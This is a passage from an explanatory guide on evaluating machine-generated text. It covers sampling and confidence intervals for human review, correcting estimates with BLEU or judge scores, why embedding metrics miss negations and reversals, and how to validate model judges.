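Expert adjudication needs a similar adjustment. An adjudicator who sees only disputed outputs and reported failures will never see an error that both reviewers passed. In the first example, suppose an adjudicator confirms that all 15 outputs that at least one reviewer failed are faulty. Each reviewer found ten of them and both found five, so the standard capture-recapture estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, which leaves about five faulty outputs among the 85 that both passed. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, so the true number is higher if they tend to miss the same ones. The adjudicator should therefore also check a random sample of the 85 against the source, and should ideally have more expertise than the reviewers.

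The published results should include the four counts for each question on the form, the share of planted errors each reviewer caught, and the number of grades the adjudicator changed. If experts and other readers both took part, their grades should appear separately, because a combined average would have hidden the split in SummEval.

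## How many outputs must be read, and how do the grades combine with BLEU?

Even reviewers who catch every error learn only about the outputs they read. Suppose they draw 100 outputs at random from a large set and fail 12 of them on correctness. The failure rate for the whole set is probably somewhere near 12%, but a different 100 outputs would have given a different count. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage estimated from a sample, runs from 7% to 20% here. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. They narrow slowly as the sample grows:

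| Outputs read | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 4% to 30% |
| 100 | 12 | 7% to 20% |
| 400 | 48 | 9% to 16% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 10% to 14% |

Comparing two systems requires reading more outputs than estimating one system's failure rate. If one system fails 12 outputs in 100 and another fails 6, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 14 percentage points, so the second system may be no better. Giving both systems the same inputs makes the comparison more precise, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports that using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the estimated difference by 16% to 181% across six sets of WMT translations.

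Finding no failures in a random sample of 100 outputs doesn't rule out a failure rate near 3%, because at that rate about one such sample in 20 would contain no failures. By the same one-in-20 standard, when reviewers find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of outputs they read. To show that a system meets Thomson and Reiter's limit of 0.001 errors per medical report, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 reports without finding an error.

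The same arithmetic gives the sample needed to find at least one example of a rare fault. If a fault occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance that n random outputs include none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a reversal occurs in 2% of outputs, reviewers need to read 149 outputs to bring the chance of finding none below 5%. If they catch only 80% of the reversals they read, they need to read 186.

These figures assume that the outputs are independent, but sentences from the same document usually aren't. A system that gets a term wrong in the first sentence may get it wrong in every later one. If the grades within a document have a correlation of only 0.05, 100 sentences from five documents give an estimate about as precise as 51 sentences from 51 documents.

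### Why the lowest scores are the wrong place to look

Reading only the outputs with the lowest BLEU scores saves time but is a poor way to find reversals, because a reversal that keeps the reference's wording scores high, as in the stroke example. If a system reverses a fact in 20 of 1,000 outputs, and all 20 have BLEU scores in the top half, reviewers who read the 300 lowest-scoring outputs would find none of them, while a random sample of 300 would contain about six.

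Low scores do point to some kinds of failure. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had crowd workers judge computer-written answers to questions from web searches. The researchers compared the verdicts with ROUGE-L, which, like BLEU, rewards overlap with a reference:

| ROUGE-L score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
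|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 285 | 19 |
| Below 0.5 | 815 | 336 |

Most of the incorrect answers had low scores, so reading the low-scoring answers first would have found faults faster than reading at random. But 71% of the low-scoring answers were correct, and reviewers who read only those answers would have missed all 19 high-scoring errors. One of the 19 gave "37 to 41 weeks" as the time when a pregnant woman can feel the fetus move. It had a perfect score because the reference gave the same wrong answer.

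### A random sample and a targeted one

A random sample is the basis for estimating how often a system fails, because every output has the same chance of selection. It is an inefficient way to collect examples of a rare fault, though. A reviewer looking for reversals will find more of them by reading outputs where reversals are likely:

- **Negations and comparisons.** The search has to cover the source and the reference as well as the output, since a system that drops a "not" leaves no negation in the output to search for.
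- **Numbers, dates and doses.**
- **Very high BLEU scores short of 100.** These outputs differ from the reference in only a few words. A program can highlight the differences, and a reviewer can often see within seconds whether the system has replaced a word with a synonym or an antonym.

The failure rate in a targeted sample is a poor guide to the system's overall rate, because the organiser chose outputs that were likely to be wrong. Targeted sampling also finds only the faults that its search rules were written to catch. For example, "The customer will refund the bank before June" swaps the parties, but the rules could miss it because it contains no negation or comparison and scores low on BLEU if the reference uses other words. Only the random sample gives such errors a fair chance of being selected.

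### Weighting the groups

Grades from a targeted group can count towards the overall rate if the organiser knows how large the group is and draws from it at random. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs involve a negation or comparison, and reviewers read 50 of those and 50 of the other 800:

| Group | Outputs | Read | Reversals found | Rate | Estimated reversals in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
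| Negation or comparison | 200 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 20 |
| Everything else | 800 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 16 |

The estimated total is 36 reversals in 1,000 outputs, or 3.6%. Pooling the grades would give 6 in 100, or 6%, because the riskier group makes up half of the sample but only a fifth of the outputs. The general formula weights each group's failure rate by its share of all outputs:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h = 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%$$

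Here $N_h$ is the number of outputs in group $h$, $N$ is the total number of outputs, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the failure rate among the outputs reviewers read from group $h$.

Dividing the outputs this way only slightly reduces the estimate's standard error, from 1.8 percentage points for a simple random sample of 100 to 1.7. But it gives reviewers six reversals to study, while a simple random sample would contain between three and four on average.

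The estimate is still rough, mainly because it rests on one reversal in the larger group. The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 0.3% to 6.9%. That interval is unreliable with so few failures, and a Wilson interval adjusted for the weighting runs from about 1.5% to 9%. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) also found intervals unreliable when they split small samples into many groups. In one test with 100 grades, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time.

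An organiser can also form the groups by automatic score, so that the sample has the same proportions of low-, middle- and high-scoring outputs as the full set. Liu and colleagues tested this on three collections of human preferences between pairs of replies, using scores from language models instead of BLEU. Without the score groups, the mean squared error of the estimated average was 7% to 62% higher for the same number of grades. They recommend starting with five to ten groups, or fewer if the sample is small, and reading the same proportion of each.

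Reading more outputs from the groups where the scores suggest uncertainty is riskier. Liu and colleagues tried it on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, and it lowered the squared error for 13 of them. For one of the others, the automatic scores in the top group were close to 1, so the rule cut that group's grades from 25 to 5. But people had found that 23% of the group's answers lacked support from the evidence, and the squared error rose by 72%. A rule that trusted high BLEU scores in the same way would direct reviewers away from reversals that closely match the reference.

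### Correcting the sample with scores for every output

BLEU can score every output, including those people don't grade, so the scores can show whether the graded sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose reviewers grade 100 of 1,000 outputs and pass 88. Sentence-level BLEU averages 30 over all 1,000 outputs but 34 over the graded ones. If outputs with higher BLEU scores pass more often, the graded sample was probably a little better than the whole set, and 88% probably overestimates the pass rate for all 1,000.

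Chaganty and colleagues make this adjustment with control variates, a standard method for reducing random error:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \alpha g_i\right), \qquad \alpha = \text{Cov}(y, g)$$

Here $y_i$ is the human grade of output $i$, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $n$ is the number of graded outputs. The output's automatic score is $g_i$, rescaled so that the scores of all outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The covariance $\alpha$ measures how strongly grades and scores rise together, and the organiser estimates it from the graded outputs.

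If the BLEU scores in the example have a standard deviation of 20, the graded outputs average (34 − 30)/20 = 0.2 on the rescaled measure. If the correlation between scores and grades is 0.3 and the grades have a standard deviation of 0.325, α is 0.3 × 0.325 = 0.0975. The correction is 0.0975 × 0.2, or about 2 percentage points, so the estimated pass rate is 86% and the failure rate is 14% instead of 12%.

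BLEU's bias against paraphrases doesn't affect this estimate, because the human grades set its level. Adding 20 points to every BLEU score wouldn't change the estimate, since the averages for the sample and the whole set would rise equally. Estimating α from the same grades introduces a small bias, but Chaganty and colleagues show that this bias shrinks faster than the random error as the sample grows. They also prove that no unbiased estimator using the same metric and grades has a lower worst-case variance.

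Statisticians now more often call this approach prediction-powered inference, after work that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Gao and colleagues write the estimator in this form:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{graded}}\left(y_i - \lambda s_i\right) + \frac{\lambda}{N-n}\sum_{\text{ungraded}} s_i$$

The second term is the average automatic score $s_i$ of the ungraded outputs, multiplied by a weight λ. The first term corrects it by the difference between the grades and the weighted scores in the graded sample. When the ungraded pool is large and λ has its best value, the formula is the control-variate estimator in another notation.

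The basic version sets λ to 1, while the later PPI++ estimates the best value from the data. In the example, with 900 ungraded outputs and BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, setting λ to 1 would give an estimate with about 5% more variance than one from the uncorrected grades. The best λ, about 0.44, would give one with 8% less variance.

### How much grading does the correction save?

If the ungraded pool is large, the number of grades needed for a given precision shrinks by the factor

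$$1 - \rho^2$$

where ρ is the correlation between the scores and grades of single outputs. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%, so 455 corrected grades are as precise as 500 uncorrected ones. Halving the work takes a correlation of about 0.71. The high correlations in many BLEU studies don't help here, because they compare average scores for whole systems.

The correlation will almost certainly be low when failures are rare. If 4% of outputs contain a reversal, and these score one standard deviation lower on BLEU than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.2 and the saving 4%, even though this separation is much clearer than BLEU achieved in the minimal-pair tests. If reversed and correct outputs have the same average BLEU score, there is no saving.

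Disagreement between reviewers reduces the saving further. Chaganty and colleagues define ρ as the correlation with the average judgment of many people, and give the variance of the corrected estimate as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_f^2(1-\rho^2) + \sigma_a^2\right)$$

The first variance, $\sigma_f^2$, measures how much outputs differ in quality, and $\sigma_a^2$ measures how much people disagree about the same output. The metric reduces only the first term. When the two variances are equal, as they were for overall ratings of summaries, a metric with a correlation of 0.3 reduces the grading needed by 4.5%, and a perfect metric reduces it by only half. The simple factor 1 − ρ² is exact only if the organiser calculates ρ from reviewers' individual grades.

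Using the metrics of the time, Chaganty and colleagues saved 7% to 13% on about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers. They estimated the savings would have been roughly 30% to 40% if people had agreed perfectly. Asking workers to correct each summary, instead of rating it from 1 to 3, cut their disagreement, relative to the differences between summaries, by almost two-thirds. But corrections cost about $0.40 per summary and ratings $0.15, so the change improved precision without necessarily saving money.

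Gao and colleagues provide more recent figures, including some for BLEU. They calculated how much human grading each metric would save in comparisons between two translation systems:

| WMT data | Saving with BLEU | Saving with the best metric |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 1.3% | 15.5% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 0.3% | 18.6% |
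| Japanese–English, 2023 | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The best metrics were all neural. These savings depend on how well a metric tracks the difference between two systems' outputs for the same input, so savings for a single failure rate could differ. A developer who planned to grade 500 outputs could skip between 2 and 22 of them by using BLEU. That may be worth doing, since the scores already exist, but the developer would still have to read at least 478 outputs.

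The correction can also make a small study look more certain than it is. In the worst of Gao and colleagues' simulations, with 20 graded outputs, a standard test detected a difference between equally good systems 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, kept the error rate near 5%.

### Sampling and correction together

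Grouping outputs by score and correcting the estimate afterwards partly overlap, since both use the scores to offset an unrepresentative sample. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) combined control variates with a sample spread evenly over documents. This reduced the average error by 14% for English–German and 23% for Chinese–English compared with simple random sampling, while either method alone reduced it by 8% to 15%. These are averages over many samples, and Saldías and colleagues warn that in any single evaluation the more elaborate estimate is only slightly more likely to be closer to the true value than the simpler one.

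Liu and colleagues found that correction helped less once the sample was well designed. After they divided the outputs into ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction lowered the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about making better use of very few grades. A 2025 proposal limits the size of the correction when there are too few grades to estimate it well. One 2026 method allows for a curved relationship between scores and grades, and another chooses which outputs people should grade next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to ranking language models when earlier votes determine which pair people compare next.

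These methods don't always beat a simpler design. On their 19 question-answering systems, Liu and colleagues tested the method that chooses which outputs to grade. It had a lower squared error than the same procedure with random selection on 18 systems, but it beat plain sampling within score groups on only four. For a first review, a random sample with sensible groups and correct weights is enough.

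### Reporting the results

A report should give BLEU and the human grades separately. Here is an invented example for a system with 2,000 outputs, of which reviewers graded a random 200:

| Measure | Outputs | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | All 2,000 | 38.4 | – |
| Failed on task | 10 of 200 | 5.0% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Failed on content | 24 of 190 | 12.6% | 8.6% to 18.1% |
| Failed on correctness | 8 of 190 | 4.2% | 2.1% to 8.1% |
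| Passed on all three | 161 of 200 | 80.5% | 74.5% to 85.4% |

The content and correctness rows exclude the ten outputs that failed on task. The last row shows how many requests got a fully acceptable answer, but developers still need the three failure rates to see what to fix. The report should give the BLEU score with its settings and number of references and, for a rewriting task, the copy baseline's score. If the organiser used weights or a correction, the report should also give the uncorrected counts.

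Readers also need examples, because "failed on correctness" covers both a wrong date and a reversed diagnosis. Each example should show the source, the output with the faulty words marked, and the output's BLEU score. The organiser should pick the examples at random from the failures, or state that they are the worst ones. A few correct outputs with low BLEU scores are also useful. Reversals found by a targeted search belong in a separate list that gives the search rule and the number of outputs read, but no overall failure rate.

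Combining BLEU and the grades into one number would hide the errors that the reviewers were looking for. Suppose one system has a BLEU score of 38 and 4% of its outputs fail on correctness, while another has a BLEU score of 43 and 8% of its outputs fail. Averaging BLEU with the percentage of outputs that pass gives 67.0 for the first system and 67.5 for the second, so the second system ranks higher even though its outputs fail twice as often.

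## Can a learned metric or a model judge replace the reviewers?

If reviewers grade 200 of a system's 2,000 outputs, 1,800 go unread. BLEU can score those, but it often can't distinguish a reversed fact from a harmless synonym. A learned metric, which uses a neural model to compare the output with a reference, might do better. So might a model judge, a general language model that grades the output against written instructions, much as a reviewer would.

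### Why opposites can look alike

Many learned metrics rely on embeddings. A model converts each text into a fixed-length list of numbers, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as a position in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two embeddings, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. An output can score high without sharing any words with the reference, which is impossible with BLEU.

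The weakness arises because the models infer what a word means from the words around it, and opposites tend to occur in the same surroundings. "Increased" and "reduced" both appear in sentences about risks, prices and doses, so their embeddings are similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares several sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a strong embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

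In a long sentence, a negation can have even less effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence about research grants, saying more funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" results in a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence results in 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that treats two texts as equivalent if their similarity is above a fixed cutoff. One such check in a system already in use missed all 56 changes of meaning. It gave a similarity score of 0.96, far above its cutoff of 0.60, to a pair in which "Withhold the study drug" had become "Administer the study drug". A tool from the LlamaIndex toolkit, which accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8, accepted between 43% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

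Despite these failures, embeddings may still contain information about negation. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by changing most of them, so a score that depends mainly on wording will favour the reversal. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But no single cutoff worked well across texts with different amounts of overlap, and the test sets were small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap.

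### NegBLEURT and later repairs

One remedy is to train a metric on sentences whose meaning has been reversed. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, did this with BLEURT, a metric that learns from human ratings. They first wrote a tool that finds a sentence's main verb and adds or removes a negation, turning "I enjoyed it so much" into "I did not enjoy it so much".

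The tool supplied part of a data set called CANNOT. Most of the rest came from Wikipedia claims paired with false versions, some of which used antonyms. The researchers added machine-written paraphrases, bringing the total to 68,780 pairs, half contradictory and half equivalent. They labelled the contradictions 0 and the paraphrases 1, mixed in some human-rated translations, and trained a very small version of BLEURT on the result. They called the new metric NegBLEURT.

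The table shows how much each metric's score dropped on the DEMETR test set after an edit, as a share of its drop when the output was empty. BLEURT-20 is a larger, standard version of BLEURT.

| Edit | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Statement negated | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |

NegBLEURT penalises a negated statement almost as heavily as an empty output. But it barely responds to shuffled words, although according to the paper it preserves or improves the detection of other errors. This may be because the small model it started from was also insensitive to swapped words. Removing the Wikipedia pairs from the training data lowered the figure for negation to 0.35 and the one for antonyms to 0.10.

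The same team trained an embedding model on CANNOT, and Truong and colleagues later tested it on other kinds of negation. In one test, a model has to match two contrasting queries with the right documents. The CANNOT model succeeded 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. On searches that exclude something, such as an actor's films other than a named one, it scored 47%, compared with 69% for the model it was built from.

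Truong and colleagues trained their own version on more varied negations and on hedged sentences, such as "I will probably go to school". It succeeded in 41% of the contrasting-query tests and lowered the score of the "hoax" sentence from 0.81 to 0.39. In 2026, Frias tried a model trained to recognise contradictions instead. It scored 0.83 on one set of texts, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session. A developer should therefore test any repaired metric on outputs from the system it will evaluate.

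### Asking a model judge the three questions

A model judge can read the instruction and the source and, without a reference, answer the questions that reviewers answer about task, content and correctness. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) had the judge grade each of three criteria in a separate call, so that the verdict on one could not affect the next. The judge could answer pass, fail or uncertain. Three of the researchers also graded 240 examples and report that the judge's verdicts closely matched theirs.

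The calls for the stroke question could look like this. The last column gives the right answers for the reversed finding, "The drug did reduce the risk of stroke in older patients".

| Question | What the judge sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task: does the output state a finding of the trial? | Instruction and output | Yes |
| Content: does it name the drug, the effect on strokes and the patients? (three calls) | Output | Yes, three times |
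| Content: does it add a point beyond those in the source? | Source and output | No |
| Correctness: according to the output, did the drug reduce the risk of stroke? | Output | Yes |
| Correctness: according to the source, did the drug reduce the risk of stroke? | Source | No |

A program then compares the last two answers and reports a correctness failure because they differ. The judge never has to decide whether the output is "good". It should be able to answer "can't tell", and it should quote the text it based each answer on so that a reviewer can check a disputed verdict quickly.

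All the questions in the table are in positive form, a precaution based on evidence from images, not text. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators obey prompts such as "a non-wooden bench". People labelled 600 images, and eight vision-language models judged the same ones. All eight models agreed less with people when asked "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?" Their kappas, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, fell by 1.3 to 18.8 points. Separate questions also worked better than a single question about the whole prompt, and raised the best model's kappa from 48 to 74. Text judges may be less sensitive to wording, but phrasing the questions positively takes no extra work.

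### A judge tested on reversed translations

Nguyen and colleagues used a model judge to check polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies something. They had six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters translate 216 sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, each in an affirmative and a negative version. According to the judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, every model preserved polarity in at least 97% of translations from English and 93% of those into English. They used a character-overlap metric and COMET only for general quality, because earlier work had found that such metrics misjudge polarity.

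The study mainly aimed to find out how the models represent negation. The researchers identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that they could add during translation to insert a negation, or subtract to remove one. To count successful reversals, they showed the judge the source and two translations without saying which they had altered. The judge reported the polarity of each translation and whether both described the same event apart from polarity.

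Human annotators then checked 1,728 attempted reversals by one model, Gemma-3-4B. The study gives the number of disagreements, and the two approximate counts follow from its other figures:

| | People: reversal succeeded | People: reversal failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: succeeded** | about 1,521 | 106 |
| **Judge: failed** | 3 | about 98 |

The judge agreed with people in 93.7% of cases, for a kappa of 0.61. Nearly all the disagreements were false positives (106, compared with 3 false negatives). People rejected about 204 outputs, and the judge accepted just over half of those. Agreement was high mostly because so many of the reversals succeeded.

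The counts don't show why the judge was too lenient. An attempt failed if the polarity stayed the same or if other content changed, and the judge may have overlooked either. Three annotators covered the four languages, apparently with one person per language, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed. The annotators also didn't check the ordinary translations, for which the judge used a different prompt. The 97% and 93% figures therefore rest on the judge alone.

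On a simpler set of short sentences, the team replaced the judge with rules that looked mainly for negation words. The rules agreed with people in 96.5% of 800 cases but were too strict, with 27 false negatives and one false positive. They have trouble with translations like "unclear" for "not clear", which keep the meaning but contain no separate negation word.

### Omissions and fluent errors

Model judges have more trouble with missing facts than with wrong ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and gave a judge the transcript. In some pairs the flawed note left out a fact, and in others it added or altered one. They tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in what it checked, whether it gave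 a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

When the flawed note had an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Judges asked about completeness flagged more notes but were not much better at telling which ones had omissions. When giving yes-or-no verdicts, they flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones.

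An omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Fox and colleagues therefore changed the task, first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one was in the note. The results for single notes were:

| Method | Omissions detected | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
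| One prompt that lists the facts and checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best method missed almost two-thirds of the omissions. Neither of the two fact-listing methods worked well when the note had stated a fact twice and only one of the statements was missing. To keep costs down, the eight judges also had little room to reason before answering. People aren't necessarily better. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors.

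The judge has to check notes against the right list of facts. A simple method that extracted about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note includes that much detail. Two models asked how important each fact was hardly agreed (kappa 0.18). Models that followed written criteria agreed more (kappa 0.66), though on a different set of facts. Since the judge can't reliably produce the list itself, it helps if a person lists the required points before the review.

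Checking individual claims also helps with fluent wrong answers. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (*Can We Trust the Judges?*, 2026) made correct answers progressively worse while keeping them fluent. In an answer about American independence, they changed the date of the declaration, then the year, and eventually replaced British rule with Spanish. Methods that split an answer into claims and checked each against the correct answer tracked the decline in accuracy better than a single grading prompt.

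Weak judges can fail even on obvious violations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a model to write pairs of answers, one that met a stated requirement and one that broke it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, where coin flips would give 25%. It approved 59% of the answers written to meet the requirement and 40% of those written to break it. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and current models are much stronger, but the recent GPT-5.6-Terra was still too lenient with the reversed translations.

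### Comparing answers as logical formulas

A program could avoid a judge's leniency by comparing the logic directly, as BLEC does for database queries. Siddiqi (2026), in *FOLBench*, proposes this for ordinary prose. A small language model translates the output and the reference into first-order logic, a formal notation for objects, properties and relations. "Every bird can fly" becomes

$$\forall x\,(\text{Bird}(x) \rightarrow \text{CanFly}(x))$$

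and "Every bird cannot fly", in the sense that no bird can, puts a negation sign before CanFly. The program turns both formulas into graphs and compares them with six measures, including whether they are logically equivalent and how many edits would make them match.

Some of these measures could repeat BLEU's mistakes. The edit measure divides the number of changes by the size of the graph, so a graph of 20 nodes with one missing negation would still score 0.95. Another measure is meant to detect swapped roles, such as "Alice is Bob's parent" and "Bob is Alice's parent". But its formula, as printed, counts the names the two statements share without regard to their order, so the swapped pair would match fully. The equivalence measure is stricter, but it could reject a correct paraphrase if the translation uses "reduce" in one formula and "lower" in the other for the same relation.

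The abstract reports a strong correlation with expert judgments, but the experiments only group labelled sentence pairs by their scores and include no expert ratings. The translation step can also introduce errors, which led Siddiqi to exclude 521 of about 17,800 pairs. FOLBench is promising for short factual statements, but it hasn't yet been shown to agree with human reviewers.

### Validating a judge

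A judge that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on the next, so the organiser has to measure agreement on the outputs under review. Reviewers should grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The organiser then publishes the four counts for each question, as in the table of reversed translations. Among the outputs that reviewers failed, the share that the judge passed matters most, because overall agreement can be high even when that share is large.

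A random sample may contain too few failures to measure the share a judge misses. If reviewers find eight correctness errors in 200 outputs and the judge catches all eight, its true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. Planted errors can provide more failures to test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) inverts an answer's meaning to see whether the verdict changes, then paraphrases and reformats the answer to see whether the verdict stays the same. *BabelJudge* (2026) removes names, corrupts numbers and cuts off endings in several languages. It also pads answers with repeated sentences to test whether a judge rewards length. For the three-question form, the organiser should add swapped roles, copied inputs and fluent answers to the wrong question.

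The organiser also needs to test the judge on different outputs from those used to improve its prompt. In one of Fox and colleagues' experiments, automatically rewriting the prompt raised a judge's results by 5.2 points on the notes used to select the prompt, but lowered them by 2.3 points on new notes. Their cutoffs for flagging a note didn't carry over to real notes from commercial products either. Because a provider can change the model behind a judge, the organiser should keep a fixed set of graded outputs and rerun the judge on it after every update.

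### Dividing the work

The case for replacing reviewers is strongest when there is too much text for them to read. A model judge can check every output against its source, and it detects many altered facts that hardly affect BLEU. The main objection is that its errors are systematic, so running it again doesn't remove them. In the study of medical notes, running the best judge eight times instead of once raised its result on omissions only from 59% to 63%.

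A judge is therefore better as a screen than as a replacement. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 outputs reverse a fact, and that the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the others:

| | Outputs | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 454 | 160 |
| Passed by the judge | 9,546 | 40 |

People who read the 454 flagged outputs would find 160 reversals, compared with about nine in a random sample of the same size. But they would miss the 40 reversals that the judge passed, so they also need to read a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag. Weighting each group's failure rate by the group's size then gives an estimate of the overall rate. The judge's verdicts can also correct the estimate from a simple random sample, as BLEU scores can. With the judge's error rates, this would reduce the grading needed by about 27%, far more than BLEU did in the translation studies.

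Before the judge runs, people have to decide what counts as a failure, including the required points and the borderline cases. They also grade the random sample and settle disagreements. When a reviewer and the judge differ, an adjudicator should check the source without knowing which verdict came from whom, since either may be wrong. Disagreements between two judges are also worth reading. A physician among Fox's co-authors reviewed ten notes on which two of the judging methods disagreed, without knowing which method gave which verdict, and sided with the fact-by-fact method every time.

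As with two human reviewers, the adjudicator should also check a random sample of the outputs that the reviewer and the judge both passed. If the adjudicator keeps finding the same kind of error in these samples, the organiser should stop relying on the judge to catch it and have people read every output where it could occur.
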